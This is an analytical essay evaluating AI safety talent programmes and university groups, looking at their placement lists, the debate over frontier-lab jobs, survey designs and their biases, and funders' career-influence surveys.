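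ERA does not publish a placement rate. It has supported more than 200 fellows and lists 27 of them with their employers, choosing people who are working to reduce risks from frontier AI. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and two at RAND. Because ERA chose whom to list, the list does not show what share of all its fellows do such work.

Some of the 27 entries are also out of date or may not be permanent jobs. ERA's list has Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to a profile higher up the same page, she now works on AI governance at Microsoft. She had been a research scholar at GovAI, a one-year visiting post. GovAI names Microsoft among the places its scholars went in 2025, so ERA and GovAI are probably counting the same move. The other three people listed at GovAI could be permanent staff, visiting scholars or fellows on another training programme.

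People who go into policy often do several programmes. Clay found 13 people who had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, as many as between SPAR and MATS, even though the two policy programmes are much smaller. Nearly a third of Talos participants had done another fellowship before or after it. A student interested in policy is quite likely to go on from a first programme to a second, so an outcome recorded at the end of the first summer may change within months.

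None of the 27 people on ERA's list works at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. ERA may have few alumni there, or it may have preferred not to advertise them. GovAI and MATS both cite alumni jobs at frontier labs as successes.

### Whether a frontier lab job is a good outcome

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether anyone should take jobs at AI labs, even on the safety teams. MATS counts jobs on those teams as safety work.

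The main argument for working at an AI lab is that the people who make AI safe need to be where it is built. Nathan Labenz raised a version of this with Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, in a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Labenz recalled that Anthropic's founders had argued, in part, that safety researchers without access to the best models would always be working on out-of-date ones. Kidd only partly agreed. He said that researchers outside the labs do excellent work on interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model, using models that anyone can download. But he thought that research on whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one needs more capable models, because some of the worrying behaviour may not appear in less capable ones.

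There is also work that outsiders can't do. A lab that wants to use a new safety technique in a product has to make sure the model still follows instructions and writes good code, and only its own staff can test this on the real system. If nobody who cares about safety takes these jobs, other people will, or the lab will leave the technique out.

Kidd gave another reason for wanting safety-minded people at frontier labs. If one company sells a model that is nearly as capable as the best one but noticeably safer, its competitors can no longer say that safety is impractical, and a government can require them to match its safety. This depends on governments being willing to act, and Kidd himself called the race between the labs reckless.

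The first difficulty is that safety work can make AI more powerful. Kidd even said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model to give answers that people prefer. Safety researchers developed it to make models do what people wanted, but it also made them far more useful, which helped bring about ChatGPT and the investment that followed. Kidd was evenly split on whether this had sped up AI unnecessarily, since he thought someone else would soon have developed the method.

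A safety researcher at a lab may do some of the harm that people associate with capabilities work. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argued that most safety research is about keeping current models well behaved, which may let companies move on more quickly to far more powerful systems, where the same methods could fail. The commenter had once believed that such work mainly backfires, but no longer did. Even the milder version of this argument would make some of the eight safety jobs in MATS's ratio worth much less than others.

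Another commenter was more concerned about incentives, and would judge a programme largely by whether it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for gaining power themselves. On this view, the better programmes put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. A lab employee with a large salary and shares in the company has obvious reasons to think the company should keep going, and this probably affects some people. Career data could only show such an effect if programmes recorded how people's work and views changed after they were hired, but the published figures mostly show where people are now.

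The broadest criticism in the same discussion was that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter argued that if those companies count, field-building has probably done much more harm than good. Others replied that anyone who blames the movement for the labs should also credit it for how many people now take the danger seriously. The post's author, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds this work, did not think AI would have arrived much later without it, and expected any speed-up it causes from now on to be much smaller because so much other money and talent is going into AI.

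That reply is fairly convincing about ordinary hires, since one more engineer at a company with thousands of staff will not change the industry as the company's founders did. It is less convincing about rare cases. A training programme whose alumni have founded dozens of organisations could also produce the founder of another frontier lab, and that person might matter more than everyone else in the programme's statistics.

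### How much harm one capabilities worker does

Defenders of the programmes often answer that safety is by far the smaller field, so each new person adds more to it. One commenter gave a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 people into each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. By this reasoning, the programme has helped even though half of its alumni went to work on capabilities.

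The ratio is a sensible measure if dangerous AI arrives once researchers have done a fixed amount of capabilities work. In that case, adding 500 capabilities researchers makes it arrive about 5% sooner, while adding 500 safety researchers increases yearly safety work by 50%. Together, these additions would result in about 43% more safety work by the time dangerous AI arrived. With the fields at their original sizes, one extra capabilities researcher would cancel out about a tenth of the benefit of one extra safety researcher.

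A tenth is close to what people at MATS have suggested. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, written around the time of the summer 2023 round, responded to critics who said programmes like MATS were feeding capabilities research. It estimated that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. The commenter who gave the eight-to-one ratio now thinks it would take about 100 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out one safety researcher, though they said ten "isn't crazy".

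All of these are guesses, and they come from people with a reason to hope that the harm is small. The arithmetic with 10,000 researchers also assumes that safety work never speeds up capabilities, which Kidd says it always does to some extent. MATS set the harm low partly because most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which it considered irrelevant to the danger. But a MATS graduate in capabilities work is probably not a typical researcher, and that reasoning doesn't apply to someone on Anthropic's pretraining team. However, *AI safety undervalues founders* observes that frontier companies were growing two- or threefold each year while funders were deliberately holding back the growth of safety organisations. If capabilities research has been growing faster, each extra person there now makes less difference.

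The table below shows how the result changes with these assumptions. It uses nine alumni in MATS's ratio, eight in safety jobs and one in a capabilities job, and counts the benefit of one safety worker as 1. The last column shows how a critic might see the same group, with three of the eight on safety teams at frontier labs and each of those three doing as much harm as a capabilities worker. The figure of three is invented because MATS does not publish the real number.

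| Harm of one capabilities worker | Net benefit if all eight safety jobs help | Net benefit if three of the eight do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 4.96 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 8 | 0 | −27 |

If all eight safety jobs help, the programme is harmful overall only if a capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as a safety worker does good. Few people seem to believe that about an ordinary employee. If the safety jobs at labs do harm, the threshold falls to 1.25 times, which is much easier to believe. The disagreement about MATS is therefore mostly about its alumni on safety teams at the labs, and much less about the roughly 9% in capabilities jobs.

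The ratio of members who enter safety work to those who enter capabilities work is unknown for student groups and could easily be worse than MATS's. MATS favours applicants who already want to reduce catastrophic risks, and it has been wary of attracting people who mainly want access to scientists at frontier labs. Student groups usually take in people who are still making up their minds, many of them computer science students who would gladly work at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. A group that led two members into safety work for every one it led into capabilities work would do net harm if each capabilities worker did more than twice as much harm as each safety worker did good.

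## Surveys of participants before and after a course

Organisers can ask everyone on an introductory course about their career plans in the first week and again in the last. This lets them look for a change much earlier than if they counted alumni who already have jobs, and it includes people who will never work on AI safety. The surveys take almost no extra effort because the participants are already in the room, but UBC's appears to be the only student group that has published answers to the same career question from the start and end of a course.

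### What UBC's group asked

In autumn 2024, the UBC group accepted 32 of the 58 people who applied for its technical introductory course. Each week, participants met in small groups for an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion, with a free dinner. Lucy and Josh surveyed them anonymously after the first session and again after the seventh and last. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

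| | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 22 | 16 |
| Mean | 3.41 | 3.69 |
| Median | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The mean rose by 0.28, about a quarter of one step on the scale. The second term has no figures because Josh forgot to run the survey.

Participants could only give whole numbers, so a median of 3.5 almost certainly means that half answered 3 or lower and half answered 4 or higher. About half the respondents therefore said they intended to work on catastrophic AI risk, both after a single evening and at the end of the course. Many of those who said so after the first evening had probably arrived with that intention.

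Lucy and Josh did not publish how widely the answers were spread, so estimating the uncertainty requires assuming a standard deviation. If it was 1.5, which is fairly wide for a five-point scale, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 1.5 × √(1/22 + 1/16), or about 0.5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 1.2. If it was 1, the interval runs from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.9. The data are consistent with a course that changed nobody's plans or one that moved the average participant most of the way from "neither" to "agree".

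Josh concluded that the course might have had a modest effect but probably not a big one. The survey is too small to rule out a big effect, so he also relied on other evidence. As a facilitator, he did not get the impression that people were changing their plans. When the group offered an optional project over the mid-term break, a few participants were interested but none did one. Two people came to a one-day project sprint just before final exams. Only one of the autumn participants wanted to help teach the course the following term. Josh admits that both projects were badly timed, but if participants had just decided to change career, more than two would probably have come to the sprint.

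The result surprised Josh. He had started the group partly because he thought students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. He offers two kinds of explanation. AI safety careers may have seemed out of reach, because paid jobs are few and competitive, UBC had no professors interested in the subject, and the city had no significant AI safety organisation. Some students also needed to satisfy their families or earn money. Alternatively, participants may not have believed the arguments strongly enough to study unpaid while applying for jobs. Josh thinks people often take months or years to absorb the case for AI risk, and that few ever rearrange their lives around an idea.

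These explanations call for different remedies, and a single question about career intentions can't distinguish between them. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone but doubts she could get a job in the field would give the same 2 as a student who thinks the subject is overblown. The wording may also have missed some students' career plans. The group had originally advertised that it covered bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction, and most of its members cared mainly about present-day harms. Someone who left the course determined to work on deepfakes could truthfully have disagreed with a statement about global catastrophic risks.

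### Who is missing from the second survey

UBC's second survey had 16 respondents, six fewer than the first. The answers were anonymous and not linked between the surveys, so nobody can tell whose were missing, and the missing answers alone could account for the result. Suppose all 16 people had also answered the first survey and none had changed their mind. Given the published means, the other six people's answers would then have to add up to 16, such as 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Removing those six answers raises the mean from 3.41 to 3.69 and leaves the median at 3.5, as in the table.

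Missing answers could also have hidden a larger effect. The keenest students are often the busiest, and some might have skipped the last session to work on something else. If the six had averaged 4.5 at the start, the other 16 would have averaged 3.0, and their mean would have risen by about 0.7.

Organisers can fix part of this by having each participant put the same made-up nickname on both forms, so that they can compare each person's answers from before and after the course. Matching the forms also reduces noise, because much of the spread in the answers comes from lasting differences between people. If the before and after answers had a correlation of 0.7, 16 matched pairs at UBC would have reduced the standard error from 0.5 to about 0.3.

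Matching each person's answers before and after an event can reveal much more than the change in the average. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long public talk at Harvard in March 2026 about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. No student group ran the event, and only four of the matched respondents were undergraduates. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but 54 people gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas two of the ten self-described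 experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

Matching participants' answers across the two surveys cannot show how the views of people who left changed. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey at Harvard, 40 had no matching answer in the second. Matching also doesn't remove the pressure to please. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to an argument may feel they should report being moved by it, even anonymously. Participants in a student group's course may feel this more strongly because the organisers have given them dinner for seven weeks. The Harvard survey also measured beliefs about risk, and Josh's experience suggests that a student can accept the argument without changing career.

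The more people drop out of a course, the more their leaving can distort a comparison of averages before and after it. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's technical course lost half its participants, and its policy course lost 15%. Suppose each course started with 100 people, 30 of whom already wanted to work in AI safety, and nobody changed their mind. If everyone who left came from the other 70, the share who wanted to work in AI safety would rise from 30% to 60% on the technical course but only to 35% on the policy course. A group can therefore put some trust in a simple comparison of averages if nearly everyone stays, but not if half the participants leave.

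Few organisations publish the response rates that readers need to judge their survey results. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) is an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes that train or support people entering the field. Only two of them give the response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes.

### Surveys from other courses

The most recent comparable data come from training programmes. All 29 participants in the January 2026 round of ARENA, a five-week technical bootcamp in London, answered surveys at the start and end. Their average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10. The rise was small because they were already very confident when they arrived. ARENA had chosen them from about 370 applicants, partly for how likely they were to pursue safety work. By the end, 28 of the 29 were in recruitment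 processes, applying for full-time safety jobs or planning to apply, but most would probably have said something similar on the first day, given their initial confidence.

*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (2025) reports a more striking result from TARA, a part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne. Of the 19 people who finished, 15 were more motivated to pursue an AI safety career than before, including six who were much more motivated. One was less motivated and blamed the difficulty of the curriculum. Only two of the 21 participants dropped out, so even if neither became more motivated, the share would fall only from 79% to 71%.

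The weakness in the Australian figure is that TARA asked the question only once, at the end. Participants had to remember how motivated they had been 14 weeks earlier, and someone who has just given up 14 Saturdays has a reason to remember a big improvement. The question also barely distinguishes a small increase in motivation from a decision to change career. When the report came out, one participant had an offer from a research programme and three others had part-time AI safety roles. Four is a good result for so short a course, but it is fewer than the 15 in the survey figure.

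Students applying for a selective AI safety course have an incentive to sound committed, so "before" answers taken from application forms may be too high and leave less room for a rise. Asking only at the end avoids this problem. UBC also avoided it, by waiting until participants had been accepted.

Older reports from student courses provide even less evidence. AIS Collab Germany, which ran discussion groups for students and professionals in 2023 and 2024, reported that around half of the participants stayed engaged throughout and about a quarter planned a long-term career in AI safety. It didn't report how many planned one at the start, so readers can't tell whether the course raised or lowered the number. After two retreats in autumn 2022 with 85 attendees in total, Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment said that multiple participants at each felt significantly more likely to pursue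 careers in alignment or related fields, but didn't give the number.

### BlueDot's 2022 course, two years later

All these surveys end with the course, so they record only participants' intentions. The most similar larger study, BlueDot Impact's review of its 2022 alignment course, followed participants into jobs, but that course was online rather than run by a campus group. Its material was similar to what students were taught on campus. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum, and the Harvard and MIT groups adapted a curriculum he wrote for their own introductory course that autumn.

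Of the 342 people offered a place, 18 were already working on AI safety. About two years later, BlueDot's staff searched for each person online, sent alumni a survey, and concluded that 123 were working on it roughly full-time.

BlueDot gives this as 37% of 342, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. A larger problem is that BlueDot barely tracked attendance in 2022 and did not know who had come to the sessions. Someone who accepted a place, never attended and later joined a safety organisation would be counted among the 123 "alumni". The study therefore measures what happened to people who got a place, whether or not they took the course.

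Subtracting the original 18 leaves 105 people, whom BlueDot divided by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they planned to do something else or had no career plans. BlueDot compared their applications with their survey answers and what they had done since, and judged that the course had redirected them. The other 85 had already wanted to work in the field and had tentative ideas about how to enter it. BlueDot counted them as accelerated because they said in the survey that they had found suitable roles sooner and were better prepared for them.

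| Who is counted | People | Share of the 342 offered a place |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working on AI safety two years later | 123 | 36% |
| Those not already doing so when they applied | 105 | 31% |
| Those BlueDot judged redirected | 20 | 6% |

Counting only the redirected people therefore reduces the headline figure by five-sixths, to 6%. Even that may be slightly too high, because BlueDot says that *most* of the 20 would not otherwise be in AI safety but counts all 20 in its conclusion. If "most" meant 12, the share would be 3.5%.

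If the course brought each of the 85 into a job six months early, it would still have added more than 40 years of work to the field. BlueDot did not estimate how many months early they started, so the actual total is unknown and could be much smaller.

Using old career plans to separate the two groups is sensible, because people wrote them before they knew how things would turn out, rather than recalling in 2024 what they had wanted in 2022. But the method could understate the course's effect. Some of the 85 had probably exaggerated their interest to get onto the course, and others might never have acted on a tentative plan, so the course may have redirected a few of them too. It could also overstate the effect, since a person with no career plan in January 2022 could have discovered AI safety by some other route during the next two years. BlueDot did not say how many of the 123, or of the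 20, had answered its survey. For anyone who had not, its staff had to infer the effect of the course from an application form and an online profile.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the 2022 course with the study's author, has since taken a more sceptical view than the study's. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* quotes him as writing in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organisers will never know which of the participants' later steps it caused. The same audit criticises BlueDot's newer claim that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, because the claim comes with no definition, denominator or method. The 2022 study has gaps but is more useful evidence than this claim.

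### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Arb concluded that 5–10% of participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of them, about a tenth, answered. Because people who answer such surveys tend to have had very good or very bad experiences, Arb also researched the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It looked for those who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing after it, not counting the camp project or anything that grew from it. It then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have started publishing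 anyway.

| Method | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without experienced researchers | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same four, if the camp redirected nobody who did not answer | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

There were too few replies to the survey to choose between 16.7% and 1.6%. Another eight respondents said the camp had nudged them but that they were already heading towards safety research. Arb preferred the 7.9% estimate and gave a 70% probability that the true figure was between 5% and 10%.

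That range is too narrow. With only eight cases among 101 people, chance alone gives a 70% interval of roughly 5% to 11%. Arb's range therefore doesn't allow for mistakes about whose career the camp changed, which could easily add more error than chance does. Arb itself warns that a beginner who publishes after the camp might have done so without it, since the camp attracts people who are already interested. An experienced machine learning researcher, on the other hand, might have switched to safety because of the camp. Counting publications also leaves out people who went into policy or engineering, and can include AI papers that have nothing to do with safety.

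Arb was not entirely independent either. The organisers paid for the work and list two of Arb's founders among the camp's alumni. Arb gives one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. But Sam Holton, who co-wrote the assessment, had expected virtually everyone to be on the way into the field already and was surprised by several clear exceptions. The camp also allowed Arb to publish the 1.6%. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, none of the other 16 programmes has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. A commenter from MATS replied that the camp had probably done so because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to.

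BlueDot's 6% and Arb's 8% support each other less than their closeness suggests. Both organisations started with people who had sought out an AI safety programme, and both identified those it had redirected by looking for a lack of earlier interest or experience. If that method overcounts, it probably does so in both cases.

Student groups might redirect a larger share, since they reach people who are still choosing a career, or a smaller one, since many of their members join out of mild curiosity. Organisers could not find out which from a survey like UBC's. Suppose a course redirects 6% of its participants, each moving from 2 to 5 on UBC's scale, and has no effect on anyone else. The mean would rise by 0.18, which is less than the rise UBC recorded. To detect a change that small reliably from unmatched answers, with the same assumed spread, organisers would need about 1,100 people in each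 survey. In a course of 32, 6% is about two people. The organisers would do better to compare each person's plans before and after the course, and ask those two what had changed their minds.

### How long to wait

UBC's two surveys were about seven weeks apart, so outside events are less likely to explain changes in career plans. But seven weeks is too short to catch the slow changes of mind that Josh describes. BlueDot waited two years, long enough for people to find jobs. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a constant subject of news. Some of the 20 people who had no interest in an AI safety career in January 2022 might have become interested by 2024 without any course, and BlueDot would count them as redirected.

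The surge in applications to SPAR suggests that general interest in AI safety has kept rising. A student group that ran UBC's survey today could therefore find a sizeable rise in career intentions even if its teaching had no effect, and a longer gap between the surveys would make this more likely. Following participants for a year would give organisers a much better record of who acted on their plans. To find out how many would have done so anyway, they would also need to survey similar students who had not taken the course.

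## What people in the field say influenced them

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed people who already work on AI risk about how they got there, with 217 respondents in 2020 and 329 in 2023. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers. Most of those groups were probably not AI safety groups, though supporters of student AI safety groups now cite the result as evidence that such groups work.

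### Two surveys by a funder

Open Philanthropy ran surveys in 2020 and 2023 to find out whether its grants for recruiting and training people were working. Both went to people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, including risks other than AI. Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey with a colleague, published the results in 2021. Some of the 2023 results appeared in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, which a member of the funder's staff wrote to encourage more people to do such recruiting and training.

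The 2020 survey was by invitation only. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity recommended people whose careers seemed likely to do a lot of good. Some of these advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part. Each could claim $200 for filling in the form, which Rose guesses took about three hours.

Respondents were first asked to think of anything since their early teens that had helped them do more good than people of similar ability and background. They then chose the four factors that had mattered most. They had no list to choose from, so the answers ranged from conversations with a named person to "my mom". About half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do as much good as possible, or to neighbouring communities.

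The 2023 survey also asked for four influences without suggesting any. The table gives the six most common answers and, for comparison, MATS.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (not defined) | 22 | 7% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
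| MATS | 6 | 2% |

University groups came first partly because the funder counted them all in one row but gave each writer a separate row. The rows for six writers (Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander) add up to 101 mentions. Some people probably named more than one, so between 37 and 101 people named at least one. A single row for writing might therefore have ranked above university groups. The groups' lead over 80,000 Hours is only 16 people, so another sample of the same size could have reversed it, but their lead over the conferences is too large to be chance.

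In the 2020 survey, the rankings changed considerably with the wording of the question. On the open questions, local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the respondents whose careers it rated most highly. The form then listed 34 organisations, writings and meeting places and asked how much each had helped. On those questions the groups came fourth or seventh, while Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second. Rose suggests that readers should perhaps ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking, because it ran the survey and could see who wrote each answer. He also looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had contradicted themselves by replacing one of their own top factors with something new when they later listed their top influences.

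In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone involved in effective altruism, 25.6% of respondents said that effective altruism groups had been among the largest influences on their ability to do good, and 38.7% chose "personal contacts". The two categories overlap, because a student who meets a friend at a group could credit either one.

### How the funder found its respondents

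According to the 2026 post, recruitment of respondents for the 2023 figures was ad hoc, and some came through organisations that recruit and train people. These organisations are more likely to know people who came through a group, which would make the share of respondents who name a group too high. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, of whom 100 would name a group. If the funder's contacts lead it to half of those 100 but only a sixth of the other 900, it will survey 50 people who name a group and 150 who don't. It will report 25% when the true share is 10%.

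The survey was also run by a funder asking about its own grants, and 60% of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The author warns that people may have had such programmes in mind because they knew who was asking, and some may also have hoped for a grant. The team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the data, but has not published a corrected figure.

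The sample also included an unspecified number of promising people early in their careers, so the share of people in the field who named a university group may differ from 25%.

Finally, the answers mostly describe events between 2020 and 2022. The author advises against treating them as up to date, but still expects university groups to have a large effect. Nobody appears to have asked people in the field the same question since. The most similar recent survey is 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about hiring. The top six programmes they suggested for building skills were BlueDot's courses, Talos, MATS, GovAI's fellowships, ERA and Pivotal. No student group was among them, but this is weak evidence about how people first enter the field, because a leader advising applicants everywhere would be unlikely to recommend a club at one university.

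### Which groups people meant

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* does not define "university group", but the category almost certainly includes effective altruism groups. Its author writes that the groups that influenced people had mostly focused on AI safety or effective altruism, and that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023 than do now. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy also made a single grant of about $405,000, under the title "University Group Support", for both effective altruism and AI safety groups in London (*Arcadia Impact*).

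Most of the 82 people probably meant effective altruism groups, because few AI safety groups existed at the time. *AI safety university organizing*, a collection of advice from organisers, reports that the number of AI safety groups grew from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years, and that many of them split off from effective altruism groups. Harvard's AI safety group had about 15 active members in its first months. Even if all of them had gone on to work in the field by 2023, they would have made up less than a fifth of the 82.

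Respondents to the 2020 survey mentioned 66 groups. Nearly all were effective altruism groups, and a few were on particular topics, such as an AI safety reading group. Open Philanthropy scored each group by how much respondents said it had helped them. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of the points, or 53% when respondents with more promising careers counted for more. This is partly because those groups were older and partly because of who took the survey. Rose reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a new group at an ordinary university would achieve.

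The evidence is still somewhat relevant to today's AI safety groups, which took many of their methods, such as reading courses and retreats, from effective altruism groups. But a student who joined an effective altruism group in 2020 to talk about malaria might have first heard about AI risk there, while students joining an AI safety group in 2026 have already chosen the subject and have probably seen it in the news. Today's groups could therefore send a larger share of their members into AI safety while changing fewer members' career plans.

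### Looking back from workers and forward from members

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative left out these qualifications when it cited the result in its appeal for new founders. It claimed that university groups are a common route into AI safety work, and as support it wrote that a 2023 survey had found involvement in them to be "the single most common career influence". It did not mention the 25% figure, how the funder found respondents, or the effective altruism groups. Coefficient Giving, which ran the survey about its own grants, also funds the Initiative indirectly, through Kairos.

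The same appeal calls university groups "among the most reliable producers of AI safety talent". A survey of people in the field cannot show that groups are reliable, because it does not reveal how many members each success required. Suppose 1,000 people work in a field and 250 of them came through a group. If the groups have had 2,500 members altogether, 10% of members entered the field. If they have had 25,000, only 1% did. The survey result is 25% in both cases. In general:

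share of members who enter = (share of workers who were members × number of workers) ÷ number of members

Nobody has published how many people have ever belonged to these groups. The number of people in the field who belonged to one is also uncertain, because the survey counted those who credited a group, and many others may have been members without thinking it important. In 2020, 155 of the 217 respondents had some contact with a local group.

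The 25% also needs to be compared with the share of group members among people who did not enter the field. If a funder surveyed graduates with similar degrees from the same universities who went into other work, and 5% had belonged to a group, then members would have about six times the odds of entering the field that non-members had (25/75 divided by 5/95). If 25% of those graduates had been members, the odds would be the same for both. Medical researchers use this design to study rare diseases, because following healthy people until some fall ill would take too long. It would suit AI safety careers, which are also rare, but it would not remove the selection effect.

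A survey of people who entered the field also misses anyone whom a group put off. Suppose 20 students would enter the field without any group. A group starts, recruits five more, and annoys five of the original 20 so much that they choose something else. The field still gets 20 people, and a survey would find at least five who owe their careers to the group, and perhaps others who give it some credit, but none of the five it put off. The 2026 post says that work of this kind can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though its author thinks the benefits have been much larger. Rose describes the 2020 results as "primarily data about success stories" and says they reveal little about people who started towards this work and then turned away.

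### What individuals credit to their groups

The 2023 respondents' written answers are not public. The 2026 post instead presents accounts from nine people who seemed to be doing valuable work, explaining how they came to do it. Its author says the selection is to some extent cherry-picked. Two of the nine work at Coefficient Giving, and a third is Ryan Kidd of MATS, which is one of the largest recipients of the team's grants. The number who praise a group therefore has no statistical meaning, but the accounts can show how a group might change someone's career.

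Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, had believed from an early age that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but did not expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading course, where he made most of his close friends. He became more worried as language models improved. At a joint retreat of the Harvard and MIT groups, he talked with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. Kaufman then did the MATS program at Redwood, took time off from his degree, and stayed on at Redwood.

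Kaufman thinks he probably needed to be around clever people who were planning careers in AI safety before he would seriously consider one himself. He imagines that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". He also thinks he probably wouldn't have his current job without the conversation in the hot tub, though he says he needed the internship at Redwood too. He says the progress of language models would have worried him even if Harvard had no group.

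Gabriel Wu's interest also began before he joined an AI safety group. When he arrived at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about risks to humanity's survival. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, so he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss these risks. He went to a long workshop in California, took a bootcamp on how AI models work internally, and applied for an internship at Redwood. He later directed Harvard's AI safety group and now works on alignment at OpenAI. People in the field disagree about whether jobs at frontier labs are a good outcome.

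Wu mainly credits the group with noticing him. Its members reminded him to apply for things and seemed to believe in him, which he thinks made him much more likely to do the bootcamp. He also mentions visits to Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and says several people persuaded him to join OpenAI. By his account, the group encouraged an interest he already had and introduced him to the next organisation.

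The only account from policy is from Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. Brewer found 80,000 Hours while searching for career advice before university, then joined Oxford's effective altruism group. Friends there argued with Brewer about AI safety, and someone in the group suggested applying to the programme now called ERA. Brewer guesses that getting serious about AI safety would have taken "like six months or something" longer without such people around. None of the other eight accounts includes an estimate of this kind. Brewer later did GovAI's fellowship and found it more helpful than ERA.

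During his physics PhD, Kidd co-organised the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland in Australia, far from most AI safety organisations. He puts the group first among seven influences, ahead of *The Precipice* and a 2022 workshop in Berkeley. He says it gave him experience of managing projects and introduced him to AI safety, although he had already read about related ideas online at school. Two research organisations turned him down before he joined the MATS pilot.

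In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism argued that groups make more difference to people at less famous universities. This is plausible because a student at Harvard has many other chances to meet AI researchers. But a group far from the field also has less to offer. Kidd had to travel to California to meet the experts and funders who helped him, and the founders of the UBC group blamed distance from the field for some of their members' inaction.

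### How groups seem to change careers

Friendship comes up most often in these accounts. Neel Nanda, who studied at Cambridge and now does safety research at Google DeepMind, had thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. Friends from the effective altruism group helped him start to think he should do something about it. The 2026 post speculates that meeting people at the same stage, especially in person, leads someone who has only read about a problem online to treat it as a possible career. If that is right, a group whose members only attend lectures may achieve little, even if the lectures are good.

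Encouraging someone to apply to a programme takes little effort. Wu and Brewer both say that someone in a group pointed them towards a particular one. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, never had time to join the Stanford effective altruism group, but its organisers invited him to help with projects at MIT, and the personal request made him feel that he had something to contribute. A membership list or an end-of-course survey would not record this kind of influence.

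Meeting a researcher can lead directly to a job. Max Nadeau worried about AI at school but didn't know that anyone was working on the problem until he met Harvard's AI safety community. He got into a workshop in the San Francisco area through people he met at university, a route he calls "extremely random". Someone there offered him a job teaching at a bootcamp run by Redwood, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. A group can make this kind of luck more likely by introducing its members to people in the field, but it can't guarantee any particular student a job.

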